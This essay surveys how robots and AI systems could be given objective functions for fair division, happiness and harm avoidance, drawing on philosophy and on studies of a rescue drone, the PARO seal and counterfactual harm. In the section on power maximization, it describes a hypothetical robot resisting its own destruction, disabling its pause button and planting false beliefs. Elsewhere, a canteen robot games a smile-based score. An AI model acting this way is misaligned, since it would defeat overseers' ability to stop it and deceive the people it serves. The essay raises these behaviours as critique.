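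Harry Frankfurt, another American philosopher, argued in 1987 that what matters morally is whether each person has enough, not whether everyone has the same. He was writing mainly about money. Applying his idea to lunch means setting a threshold, here 8, and deciding how to count the people below it. Counting the number of people favors Y, where only Ana falls short, even though she is worse off in Y than in the other two lunches. Adding up the shortfalls favors Z. Another version, which Brandão and colleagues attribute to the philosopher John Skorupski, maximizes the total subject to a minimum for everyone. A minimum of 5 selects Y, a minimum of 6 or 7 selects Z, and no lunch meets a minimum of 8.

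*Why not More Equality?* gives the usual objection to sufficiency, that it allows inequalities above the line even when nothing, such as effort or choice, justifies them. Once Ana and Ben reached 8, the robot could give everything else to Chloe.

### Need and desert

These formulas use only the diners' welfare after lunch. Principles of need and desert require other facts about them.

"To each according to his need" is Karl Marx's phrase, although he did not offer it as a theory of justice. Suppose Ana needs 600 kcal, Ben 800 and Chloe 1,000, and the kitchen has only 1,800. The robot could meet three-quarters of each person's need, with servings of 450, 600 and 750 kcal, or leave everyone 200 kcal short, with servings of 400, 600 and 800. Both divisions are by need, and the slogan contains no rule for choosing between them or for handling a surplus.

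People also disagree about who should judge what someone needs. *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human–computer interaction* distinguishes between views in which groups define their own needs, socialist views in which society usually assesses them, and utilitarian attempts to measure them impersonally. The food charity that ranked food banks by the number of poor people nearby used an impersonal formula for need.

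Desert ties people's shares to what they have done, an idea at least as old as Aristotle. If Ana worked one hour in the kitchen, Ben two and Chloe three, lunch Y gives each of them 5 points an hour, which is perfect if desert is measured by hours worked. If Ana worked three hours and Chloe one, Y is the worst of the three lunches by that measure, even though every score in the table stays the same.

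The standard objection is that much of what people achieve comes from luck. Parfit develops it in stages. Few people think that someone deserves a windfall, like fruit that falls on their side of a fence. A farmer with better soil is lucky in a similar way, and so is someone born with more talent. Even the ability to make an effort may be a talent. Parfit notes that most egalitarians stop before the last stage, at which bad choices also count as bad luck. He also warns that showing that an advantage is undeserved doesn't show that anyone should redistribute it. A designer who wants to reward only effort would need to separate it from talent, which can't be done with a record of hours in the kitchen.

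### How the shares came about

Desert is one way in which the justice of a division can depend on how it came about. Robert Nozick, an American libertarian, denied that anyone can judge a division just by looking at who ends up with what. Goods usually already have owners, and he held that any distribution resulting from free exchange between them is just. Suppose the robot serves three equal trays, and Ana and Ben then give Chloe their puddings in return for a lift home. A robot that equalizes what is on the trays would take the puddings back. Libertarians object that enforcing such patterns conflicts with liberty and self-ownership, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* reports. But the trays would look the same if Chloe had stolen the puddings, and then the robot would be right to return them.

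The way a good is allocated can matter too. Parfit gives the example of a good that can't be divided, where justice may require only a fair lottery. When one pudding is left over, every formula in the table gives the same score whoever gets it, as long as the three numbers stay the same. A robot that gives the last pudding to Chloe every day gets the same daily score as one that draws lots, although counting puddings over a month would reveal the favoritism.

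Parfit also imagines that a gust of wind blows goods away from people who were about to share them equally, and scatters them unequally. If equal shares matter only as a safeguard against favoritism, nobody has a reason to correct the result, because favoritism didn't cause it. The same reasoning applies when a robot's unsteady hand puts 510 g on one tray and 490 g on another. But the squared-difference formula gives this accident the same penalty as a deliberate difference of the same size.

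The timing of a robot's help may affect how fair people think the robot is. In *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction*, 40 people played two-minute games of Space Invaders against one robot while a second robot helped both players. The helper favored one player during the first half of some games and during the second half of others. Participants' judgments of its fairness shifted with the timing. A formula that totaled the help each player received would not distinguish an early bias from a late one of the same size.

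Another objection is that a formula for distribution may leave out how people stand toward one another. Elizabeth Anderson, an American philosopher, argues that equality is mainly about people living together as equals, without some ranking above others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly describes egalitarianism as a view about how people are treated as well as about distribution. A canteen robot could serve everyone the same lunch but send the diners on free meals to a separate hatch and call out their names. Those diners' welfare scores might drop if they felt humiliated, but if they had grown used to it, the scores might not change, and Anderson's complaint would still apply.

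These objections count against formulas that use only final shares. An objective function can also score a course of action, so a designer could reward equal chances of getting the pudding or forbid the separate hatch. Equal chances are easy to program. Nozick's theory would require a record of who agreed to what and a test for whether they agreed freely. Equal standing is even harder to program, because a designer can forbid the hatch but can't list every way of treating somebody as an inferior.

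### A rescue drone over Oxford

Brandão and colleagues tested definitions of justice in a robot's route planner. They simulated a drone that searches for disaster victims in Oxford, England. It leaves a base in the city center, uses census data to find populated areas and must return before it runs out of range. A thorough search around the base finds many people, but because the center is full of students, more than half of them are aged 20 to 24, compared with about 15% in the city as a whole.

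The researchers wrote formulas for maximin, priority, two kinds of sufficiency, fixed target ratios between groups, and demographic parity, which gives members of every group the same chance of being found. They ran simulations with parity and with target ratios. When their planner aimed for parity by age, it produced routes on which people aged 20 to 24 made up 17% to 22% of those found. One of these routes found slightly more people than the thorough search, because it passed through crowded districts of both young and old. But older people live farther out and are more scattered, so the fairest routes found fewer people in total, and none achieved exact parity.

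The planner that produced these routes can't guarantee that they are the best available. Faster planners can, but only if a route's score is the sum of its parts' scores, and parity can't be added up this way. A district of students and a district of pensioners are each very unlike the city, yet a drone that visits both may find a balanced mix. When the researchers scored each small area separately and added up the scores, the drone found a similar number of people, about 33,000, but unfairness doubled. The faster planners' guarantee would apply only to this summed score, which is a proxy for parity.

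When the target was equal numbers of men and women, the drone found fewer men and fewer women than it did under parity by gender, an example of levelling down. A planner that was fair by ethnicity left the results skewed by age and gender.

Even perfect parity would not match what rescuers aim for. Brandão and colleagues note that disaster ethics puts the people most at risk first, while parity gives a healthy student the same chance of being found as a frail pensioner. The planner also needs statistics on who lives where. Brandão (2020), in a shorter workshop paper with the same main title, adds that these are hard to obtain in many humanitarian emergencies.

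### How people share when they have no stake

If nearly everyone favored the same principle, a designer could adopt it. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, looked for one by asking people in the United States to choose a drink for two hotel guests. Each participant saw 20 tables showing how much each guest would enjoy four drinks. In one table, the drinks were worth 3 and 4 to the two guests (the most equal), 5 and 8 (the best for the worse-off guest), 4 and 11 (the highest total), and 2 and 12 (the most for one guest). The researchers then worked out which of these rules best described each person's choices.

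When participants played the hotel manager themselves, maximin best described the choices of 83% of them. When they chose what a robot manager should serve, the figure was 63%. Each group had only about 35 people, and the researchers found no significant difference between the conditions. In a third version, participants imagined being one of the guests without knowing which. This resembles Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance" about their place in society. Maximin best described the choices of 48% of this group. Some participants treated the choice as a gamble and reasoned that one of the guests might as well be very happy.

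Most participants who served two drinks in a row balanced the guests' enjoyment over both drinks instead of applying maximin to each one separately. Applied to both drinks together, maximin described the choices of 87% of the participants. A robot that copied these choices would need a rule for how many rounds to balance over, much as the canteen robot needed one for how far back to count Chloe's meals.

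Moore and colleagues ran a similar test and got a different result. Participants, also in the United States, imagined that a health department had to choose among three proposals affecting three equally large groups, for instance by cutting waiting times or the cost of a visit. In the main scenarios, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101 units. The researchers picked cases in which the Nash product and the total favored different proposals. They collected 216 answers in each of four conditions, which showed participants different charts or none. In each condition, 116 to 165 answers matched the Nash product and 24 to 38 matched the total. Random guessing would have produced about 72 matches for each. Participants also preferred the Nash product where it disagreed with maximin.

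Gates and colleagues did not test the Nash product, so some of the people they classed as following maximin may have been following a milder rule. The wording may also matter, since one study asked which drink to serve and the other asked for the "best compromise". The charts probably helped too, since without them participants often missed even the proposals that both rules favored. Gates and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people preferred to maximize average income above a guaranteed minimum, while Moore and colleagues cite another in which people preferred maximizing the total to maximin. Most people seem to want something between the greatest total and strict equality, but these studies differ on where.

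The choice of formula may not matter very often. When Moore and colleagues applied the total and the Nash product to 98,694 moral judgments, the two rules gave different results in 1,521 cases (about 1.5%). In their own randomly generated scenarios, the results differed 17% of the time. A designer could check how often the results differ in the canteen before debating which rule to use.

### One principle for one setting

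People who call for "equitable" robots usually don't say which of these principles they mean. *Mapping justice* compares six conceptions of justice by asking who should receive goods, which goods, and on what basis. The Robots for Social Justice framework leaves the basis open, but the choice makes a practical difference, even though an arrangement made on any of these bases could be called equitable. *Mapping justice* describes a community food network in which a pizza-maker switched from organic to ordinary flour to save money. From a market point of view, this was a free choice at a fair price. A utilitarian would weigh the environmental damage against the harm to members who couldn't afford organic pizza, and a communitarian would ask what the network's members had come together to do. Some food networks charge richer members more to subsidize poorer ones, which makes sense if food should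 be distributed according to need.

A designer might reply that a robot needs only one well-argued principle for one setting. In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben (2019) goes further and defends maximin across transport, rescue and security. He argues that morality evolved to solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested individuals, and that maximin solves it best. On this view, engineers should work on that problem directly instead of copying people's intuitions, which have at times led people to approve of slavery and genocide. Leben warns that a robot built from a "sampler platter" of principles would have nothing to unify its decisions.

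Leben is right that a robot has to act on something definite, and that its designer should be able to defend it. His case for using maximin everywhere is weaker. Even if maximin is the best way to keep people cooperating, someone who thinks justice also concerns desert or ownership will deny that justice is only about cooperation. Maximin is also hard to accept in a rescue. Suppose a drone can either raise one trapped person's chance of survival from 1% to 2% or raise the chances of 30 others from 50% to 90%. If maximin is applied to survival chances, it sends the drone to the one person.

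The more modest reply works better, because many settings already have a principle that people accept. Hospitals, for example, rank patients by urgency, and Brandão and colleagues suggest that a hospital robot could follow that ranking. They also suggest that self-driving taxis could guarantee a minimum service in every part of a city, as public transport often does. For systems that shape people's life chances, Gabriel adds a condition from Rawls that a company's private goals would not meet: citizens must be able to know the grounds of a decision and accept them, despite their different beliefs about what is good.

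A designer who chooses a principle this way still has to justify specific numbers. A hospital has to decide how much more a visit to an urgent patient should count than a visit to a less urgent one, and a taxi company has to decide how long a wait is too long. People can settle such questions by argument or by vote, and those who lose can at least see which decision went against them.

A well-chosen principle can also change when it is written as a formula. For groups of people, Brandão and colleagues describe Rawlsian fairness as maximizing the chance of being found for the group least likely to be found. But their formula maximizes the least-found group's share of the people found. Shares always add up to 100%, so with two groups the best possible score is an even split, however few people the drone finds. A trip that found ten men and ten women would score higher than one that found 1,000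 men and 1,100 women.

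## Happiness as a quantity

A formula for dividing welfare needs a number for how well off each person is. In the comparison of the three lunches, those numbers were given, but a real robot would need some measure of happiness to get them.

"Happiness" can mean a state of mind or a life that goes well for the person living it. Philosophers usually call the second well-being. Most theories of well-being equate it with one of four things: feeling pleasure, getting what one wants, being satisfied with one's life, or having certain goods such as health and friendship.

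### Four accounts and what a robot could measure

Jeremy Bentham thought that pleasure was "the only good" and pain "without exception, the only evil" (quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *The Experience Machine*). A camera that scores facial expressions is the obvious way to measure pleasure, but it is unreliable because people also smile out of politeness or embarrassment. A canteen robot could raise its score by withholding each pudding until the diner smiled, even if the diner was no happier.

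Even a perfect pleasure meter would face an objection. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a device that stimulates a person's brain so that she thinks she is writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floats in a tank with electrodes attached. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in for life. According to Hauptli (2013), in *Lecture Supplement on Robert Nozick's "The Experience Machine"*, Nozick's first reason is that people want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them. A robot that maximized pleasure would choose the tank over any less pleasant real life.

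The Philosopher's *A Closer Look at Nozick's Experience Machine* (2015) replies that Nozick's argument needs another premise, that people necessarily desire whatever is best for them. Someone might refuse the machine out of fear or habit and be worse off for it. This is a fair defense of hedonism (the view that only pleasure counts) as a theory, but a designer who relied on it would be building a robot to give people a life they had refused.

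If happiness is getting what one wants, the tank is bad for someone who wants to write a real novel, because she never writes one. A robot could estimate what people want from what they choose. But Ben may choose the stew every day only because nobody told him there was a curry, and a gambling addict keeps choosing the slot machine. A robot could also raise its score by steering people toward wishes that are easy to grant. Parfit raised a problem that remains even if the robot knows exactly what people want. He imagined meeting a seriously ill stranger and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. If the stranger recovers years later and Parfit never hears of it, his desire is satisfied, but it is hard to see how his life has gone any better.

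The robot could instead ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, say from 0 to 10, which leaves each person to decide what matters. But someone in Nozick's tank would presumably answer 10, and people also adapt to their circumstances. Suppose a care home locks the door to its garden, and a resident's answer drops from 7 to 4. A year later she has stopped thinking about the garden and answers 7 again, though the door is still locked. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that people who have been deprived for a long time often learn to want little, so their contentment is weak evidence that they are doing well. Adaptation can also be a real recovery, as when someone who has lost a leg takes up new interests and enjoys life again. The robot can't tell from an answer of 7 whether a person has recovered or has learned to want less.

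Lists of goods avoid this difficulty because they can count a locked door against the care home whether or not the resident minds it. They usually include health, friendship, knowledge and achievement. A robot could track some of these through indicators such as blood pressure or hours spent in company, but the hours also go up if the robot seats Chloe every day beside a man she can't stand. The designer also has to decide how to weigh an hour of company against a change in blood pressure, and a resident who prefers solitude can reasonably question why company is on her list.

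### Answers without distances

Questionnaire answers rank "very happy" above "pretty happy" and "pretty happy" above "not too happy", but they don't show how far apart these feelings are. Suppose a robot asks ten residents in each of two wings of a care home how happy they are. In the east wing, all ten answer "pretty happy". In the west wing, six answer "very happy" and four answer "not too happy".

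| Points for not too, pretty and very happy | East wing average | West wing average |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 1, 2.5 and 3 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

Both sets of points preserve the order of the answers, but a robot that helps the less happy wing would go east with the first set and west with the second.

The economists Bond and Lang show in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (2016) that the same thing can happen even when the answers seem to favor one group. In their example, 20% of group A are very happy, 60% pretty happy and 20% not too happy. In group B the figures are 28%, 53% and 19%. Group B has a larger share of people at the top and a smaller share at the bottom, so its average score is higher under any scoring that gives more points for happier answers.

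But each answer covers a range of feelings. A common statistical method assumes that happiness in each group follows a bell curve, places the boundaries between the answers at 0 and 1, and finds the curves that best fit the percentages. Group B's curve has a higher average than group A's, 0.60 against 0.50, but it is also wider, with a standard deviation of 0.68 against 0.59. In this model, people in group B below the 13th percentile are less happy than those at the same percentile in group A, while people above it are happier.

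The scale of the bell curve is also a choice. If $x$ is a person's happiness on that scale, then $-e^{-cx}$, with $c$ above zero, keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the distances among the unhappy. For a group with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average becomes

$$-e^{-c\mu + c^2\sigma^2/2}$$

With $c$ at 3, this gives −1.07 for group A and −1.32 for group B, so group A is now happier on average, even though nobody has changed an answer. Bond and Lang prove that a rescaling can reverse the ranking whenever the two curves differ in width, as they almost always do in large samples. In the published version, *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), they examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and rejected the conditions for ranking groups without extra assumptions.

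A rescaling that is mathematically possible may be a poor description of how people answer. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) found in experiments that many people treat the steps of a scale as equal or nearly equal, and that extreme departures from this are rare. They then reproduced 73 economics papers on wellbeing. Some plausible rescaling could reverse about 25% of the results, compared with about 60% when they allowed any rescaling that kept the order of the answers.

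This is fairly reassuring for a designer who only needs to know whether company makes people happier. It is less reassuring for one who must weigh company against food, because the robot's choices then depend on the relative size of the two effects. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the effects of unemployment and income kept their direction fairly reliably, but that their relative size could vary substantially even under plausible rescalings.

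*Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) proposes avoiding the problem by comparing medians. Rescaling leaves the same person in the middle, so group B stays ahead of group A. But a robot that maximized the median would gain nothing by making the unhappiest resident happier unless it lifted her past the middle. In the care home, it would rate the west wing as very happy even though four residents are not.

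### Comparing Ana with Ben

Adding up happiness also requires comparing one person's happiness with another's. Suppose Ana rates the pudding 9 and the soup 6, while Ben rates the pudding 4 and the soup 6. If the robot can serve only one dish, the pudding wins by 13 to 12. But if Ben is reserved, and each of his points stands for as much happiness as two of Ana's, the soup wins by 18 to 17.

In 1932 the British economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could show whether one person is more satisfied than another. Ana can examine her own satisfaction, but nobody can observe both hers and Ben's to compare them. The Happier Lives Institute's *the comparability of subjective scales* recounts that economists came to associate utility with preferences and "effectively gave up on measuring or comparing people's feelings". Their interest began to return in the 1970s.

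John Harsanyi, a Hungarian-American economist, argued in the 1950s that people compare one another's happiness all the time, by imagining being in someone else's place with that person's tastes and upbringing. He assumed that people are psychologically alike apart from such differences. If two people's histories, bodies and behavior match in every relevant way, nobody has a reason to suppose that one feels twice as much as the other. This assumption can't be proved, but neither can the belief that other people feel pain, yet people routinely act on it.

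Harsanyi's answer makes it reasonable to compare people's happiness, but it doesn't give the robot a conversion rate between Ana's points and Ben's. A designer could rescale everyone's scores so that each person's worst lunch counts as 0 and their best as 1. That would correct for Ben's reserved scoring, but would also give a man who mildly prefers soup as much influence as a woman for whom pudding is the high point of the week.

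### A robot seal for people with dementia

Researchers have tested robots meant to improve wellbeing. The best known is PARO, which looks like a baby harp seal and weighs about as much as a newborn baby. It has five sensors and responds to people by moving its tail and flippers, opening and closing its eyes, and making seal sounds.

Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*, ran what was then the largest trial of PARO, a robotic seal, with 415 residents of 28 care facilities in Australia. In nine facilities, residents spent 15 minutes alone with PARO three times a week for ten weeks. In ten others, residents got a PARO with its robotic features switched off, and the remaining nine continued their usual care.

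People with advanced dementia often can't answer questionnaires reliably, so trials like this depend on what others can observe. The researchers filmed the residents and recorded how long they showed pleasure, anger, sadness, anxiety, a neutral expression or agitation, and how long they looked at the seal or talked to it. Care staff also filled in a questionnaire about the residents' agitation over the previous two weeks. The table gives the main results after ten weeks, with significant differences expressed in standard deviations.

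| Measure | PARO against the switched-off seal | PARO against usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | more, by 0.61 | no seal to look at |
| Talking to the seal | more, by 0.29 | no seal to talk to |
| Showing pleasure | no significant difference | more, by 0.20 |
| Agitation on video | no significant difference | less, by 0.12 |
| Agitation rated by staff | no significant difference | no significant difference |

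PARO's robotic features mainly increased the residents' engagement. A designer who used engagement as a proxy for happiness would judge PARO clearly better than the plush toy, while one who used pleasure or agitation would see little reason to switch it on. PARO did produce more pleasure than the toy in the first week, but the difference was no longer significant by the fifth. Five weeks after the sessions ended, the researchers found no remaining benefit.

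Some of the measures are hard to interpret. Both seals reduced the time residents spent with a neutral expression, but this is not clearly an improvement, because a neutral expression also disappears when someone gets angry. Residents with PARO showed more anger than those in usual care in weeks 1 and 5. The videos showed that this anger came from a small group, and that it arose because PARO had interrupted them, other residents kept handling it or someone took it away. Residents who were angry at losing the seal may have been enjoying it. The two measures of agitation gave different results, perhaps because many staff left the questionnaire incomplete.

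*Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* summarizes a later paper in which Moyle's team used armbands to measure movement. Residents with PARO reduced their steps more, by day and by night. They may have wandered less restlessly, or just sat more. The studies in the review used more than a dozen scales, including ones for depression, loneliness, wandering and apathy. A robot that did well on wandering by keeping people in their chairs might do badly on apathy.

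In a newer hospital study, *PARO Robot Interaction Decreases Pain and Agitation Scores in Hospitalized Older Adults*, Cacchione, Munsterman and colleagues (2023) enrolled 87 patients with dementia or delirium. Forty-five had two one-hour sessions with PARO, and the others had visits from a research assistant, which helps separate the robot's effect from the effect of attention. Pain and agitation scores fell with PARO. These are worthwhile results for patients in distress, but delirium makes some people withdrawn instead of restless, so a low agitation score can't show whether a quiet patient is content.

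Results also depend on who gets the robot. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people with dementia* describes a study in which residents with milder impairment and less agitation gained more from PARO, a robotic seal. In another study, people with severe dementia kept a stable quality of life and used less psychotropic medication, but trained nurses led those sessions, so these results can't be attributed to the robot alone.

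### Power in place of happiness

A designer could try to avoid defining happiness. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham (2025) propose a robot that would try to keep Ana able to reach whatever goals she might have, without estimating how happy she is or even what she wants. They argue that people's preferences change and that their behavior doesn't reveal them unambiguously. The proposal draws on Sen's work on capabilities. It handles adaptation well because a locked garden door reduces a resident's power even after she has stopped minding.

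For each possible goal $g$, such as being in the garden, the robot estimates $C_g$, the chance that Ana would reach it if she tried. The estimate allows for her mistakes and for how other people are likely to behave. In the later version, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, it also counts for less the longer the goal takes to reach. Ana's power, in bits, is

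$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

Both papers suggest setting ζ to 2, which makes unreliable options count for little. If Ana can reach either of two goals with certainty, her power is log₂(1 + 1), or 1 bit. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, she can reach each outcome with a chance of one half. Her power is then log₂(4 × ¼), or 0 bits.

The robot combines everyone's power at a given moment into one number, which it tries to keep high over time:

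$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms, including one that favors moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one. Their 2025 paper uses the same sum but applies a further exponent to it, to discourage the robot from trading people's power today against their power tomorrow. When ξ is 1 and every option is certain, each person adds one divided by her number of options to the sum. The formula then ranks outcomes by people's options in the same way that the strong version of priority ranked the lunches by welfare.

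The parameter ξ sets how firmly the robot protects people with few options. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe can each choose between two things, and ξ is 1. No increase in Ben's options alone could make up for taking away Ana's choice. But raising both Ben's and Chloe's options from two to five would, because the sum falls from ½ + ½ + ½ = 1.5 to 1 + ⅕ + ⅕ = 1.4, and a lower sum means a higher $P$. In general, gains to $k$ others in the same position can't make up for taking away a person's last choice between two things if $k$ is at most $2^{\xi} - 1$. To ensure this for a thousand others, the designer needs a ξ of about 10.

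Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small simulated grid where a locked door stood between a person and her goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without any information about where she wanted to go. The measure also gives the robot a reason not to overwhelm people with choices. If β describes how reliably a diner picks the dish she wants, the best number of dishes to offer is about $(e^{\beta} - 1)/(\zeta - 1)$. When β and ζ are both 2, the best number is about six, and she picks the dish she wants about 60% of the time.

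### What a count of possible goals omits

The formula gives every possible goal the same weight. Suppose Dev can spend the afternoon with his sister or in any one of three empty storerooms, which gives him 2 bits of power. Losing access to the storerooms would reduce his power by 2 bits, while losing the afternoon with his sister would reduce it by only 0.42. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a separate goal, and Dev's measured power would rise if the designer divided each storeroom into four corners. Heitzig and Potham list the choice of goals and the level of detail among the possible sources of failure, and call for independent testing. They also suggest weighting goals by how likely people are to have them, but the robot would then need to know what people want, and their proposal was designed to avoid that requirement.

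The count includes comfort and enjoyment only as goals someone might pursue. This matters most for people who can pursue few goals. Fifteen minutes with PARO, a robotic seal, gave some residents pleasure but enabled them to do little new beyond stroking it.

The robot's own usefulness creates a different problem. Since people can reach more goals with its help, it would probably stop them from destroying it, and it might disable its pause button if it judged its help important enough. It might also give people false beliefs about one another when this made their goals easier to reach. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge these effects but say it is unclear whether they are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase human power by the robot's measure. That defense holds only if the measure is right. A resident who wants to get rid of the robot or know the truth about her neighbors can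 object to being overruled or deceived, even if she has more options overall.

The result also depends on whose power the robot counts. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured power differently, as the influence a person's actions have on what happens over the next three steps. They trained assistants to help one user in simulated five-by-five grids and checked what happened to a bystander. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, assistants that maximized the user's power reduced the bystander's in 27% to 56% of the grids, depending on what the assistant could do. Assistants that inferred and pursued the user's goal did so in 49% to 96%. The highest figure came from assistants that could freeze the bystander in place, possibly because they treated the bystander's movements as noise.

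Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's power. Among 106 grids in which the original assistant had reduced the bystander's power, the new one increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. The researchers weighted both people equally and note that there is no ground truth about whom the assistant should put first.

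## Avoiding harm as a rule or a cost

Harm seems easier to define than happiness, since almost everyone would agree that a burn or a broken hip is harmful. A designer could forbid a robot to cause harm, or subtract points from its score when it does. Either way, the robot needs a test that distinguishes harmful actions from harmless ones.

According to the most widely accepted definition, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account. If a canteen robot spills hot soup on Ana, she has a burn she would not otherwise have had, so the robot has harmed her.

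### Four hard cases

The definition goes wrong when something else would have done the same damage. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone that bombs a refugee camp after mistaking it for a rebel camp nearby. The rebels were about to attack the refugees and would have killed them all. Since the refugees would have died anyway, the definition implies that the drone did not harm them, which is hard to believe.

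The definition can also count too much as harm, because it includes failures to help. In a standard example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so by the definition Batman has harmed him. A robot that applied the definition literally would have to count every favor it didn't do as a harm.

If harm is judged on balance, a surgeon's cut doesn't count as harm because the cure outweighs it, but a careless injury during a successful operation may not count either. Suppose a surgical robot saves a patient's life but carelessly nicks an artery, which keeps her in hospital for another month. She is still far better off than she would have been without the operation, so by that comparison the nick did no harm. Compared with the same operation done properly, it did harm her. Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing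 robots that do no harm*, argue that a surgical robot has to accept the planned incision but still treat the nicked artery as a harm, although both are wounds.

A robot may also take a risk and be lucky. Suppose it carries boiling soup over a child's head, with a 1% chance of spilling it, and spills nothing. The child is no worse off, so there was no harm under the definition. A robot that learns only from harm it has caused has a 60% chance of making 50 such trips without a penalty. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, therefore measure both the harm that occurred and the harm expected beforehand. If a burn counts as 50 points, the expected harm of every trip is half a point, whether or not the soup spills.

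### What to compare with

The baseline is the situation with which an outcome is compared. Beckers and colleagues show how much depends on it with the example of a self-driving car that is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car. The manufacturer assumes that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures the driver, Bob. He says that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved around the stationary car unhurt. On a scale where 0 is the worse crash, into the stationary car, and 1 is no injury, Bob ends up at 0.5, so whether he counts as worse off depends on which of these outcomes is the baseline.

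| Baseline | Bob's outcome there | Effect of hitting the fence |
|---|---|---|
| The car does nothing | 0 | better off by 0.5 |
| The car alerts Bob, who needs 10 seconds | 0 | better off by 0.5 |
| The car alerts Bob, who drives as well as he thinks | 1 | worse off by 0.5 |

Bob and the manufacturer can agree about every injury and still disagree about whether the car harmed him.

Custom and duty can also set the baseline. Beckers and colleagues point out that a waiter in the United States who gets no tip has a fair claim to have been harmed, while a waiter in a European country where nobody expects tips does not. Richens and colleagues compare a doctor who fails to give a dying patient the treatment that guidelines require with a passing stranger who doesn't treat the patient either. The doctor did harm because the natural baseline for a doctor is the required treatment, while the stranger's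 is doing nothing. A robot's sensors would record the same inaction and death in both cases.

### A formula for counterfactual harm

Richens and colleagues turn the standard definition into a formula. The designer names a default action to serve as the baseline. If the robot takes action $a$ and the outcome is $y$, the harm is

$$h(a, y) = \sum_{y^*} P(y^* \mid a, y)\,\max\bigl(0,\; U(y^*) - U(y)\bigr)$$

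$y^*$ ranges over the outcomes that the default action might have produced, $P$ is the probability of each one given what actually happened, and $U$ is how good an outcome is for the person. Taking the maximum with zero prevents cases in which she would have been worse off under the default from canceling out the harm. A matching formula measures benefit, and expected benefit minus expected harm equals the ordinary gain in expected utility over the default.

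The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%.

| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover | 80 | 80 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 10 |

An objective function that counts recoveries rates the treatments equally. Doctors would prefer treatment 1, because it never kills anyone who would have lived. Richens and colleagues capture this preference by subtracting a penalty from the utility:

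$$V = U - \lambda h$$

With recovery worth 1 point, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any λ above zero favors treatment 1.

The penalty only subtracts from the robot's score, so a large enough benefit can outweigh the harm. With λ set to 9, a robot would kill one person who would otherwise have lived if that saved eleven others. Hutler and colleagues take the medical principle of nonmaleficence, "do no harm", to forbid killing one person to save five, but any finite λ permits killing one person to save some larger number. An absolute rule against harm forbids too much. It would rule out most useful drugs, because they leave somebody worse off, and a robot that may never accept any expected harm couldn't carry hot soup, because it might spill and burn someone. The robot's designer would have to decide how small a risk to permit.

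Avoiding risk differs from avoiding harm. In another example from Richens and colleagues, an assistant program manages Alice's $80 investment, which has an expected return of $100 but could return much more or less. The program can multiply the stake by up to 20, cancel the investment, or make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain. If it maximizes the expected return, it multiplies the stake by 20. If it penalizes variation, it never makes the trade, because the trade leaves the variation unchanged, and it may even cancel the investment. If it penalizes harm strongly enough, it makes the trade, which can't leave Alice worse off than leaving the investment alone.

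### Why a penalty on outcomes can fail

Richens and colleagues also prove a theorem about objective functions that depend only on circumstances, actions and outcomes, not on what would have happened otherwise. Such a function can work well in one environment, but there is always some possible change in how actions lead to outcomes that would give a needlessly harmful action the top score, even if the robot retrains. An action is needlessly harmful if another action would do the person at least as much good on average, with less expected harm. The theorem requires at least two alternatives to the default action, and it doesn't apply if people care only about which action the robot takes, not about the outcome.

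The two treatments show why this happens. Suppose a designer subtracts extra points for deaths after treatment 2, and the robot correctly chooses treatment 1. Then the disease changes, so that treatment 1 now sometimes kills patients and treatment 2 sometimes does nothing. Both still have a recovery rate of 80%. The robot's data look the same as before, so it keeps choosing treatment 1.

In a more realistic calculation, Richens and colleagues used a model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, based on clinical trials. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and with λ at 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. A lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the average effect by only 2%. But the only outcome modelled was symptom severity, so "harm" meant worse symptoms than without the drug, and a side effect such as weight gain would not have counted.

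### Harm as a matter of causes

Beckers and colleagues instead define harm in terms of causation. They set a default level of well-being for the person rather than a default action for the robot. An action harms her if she ends up below that level and choosing that action over some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. They test for causation by changing the action while keeping some other facts as they actually were. In the drone case, one such fact is that the rebels killed nobody. If that fact is held fixed, the refugees would have lived without the bombing, so the bombing caused their deaths and harmed them.

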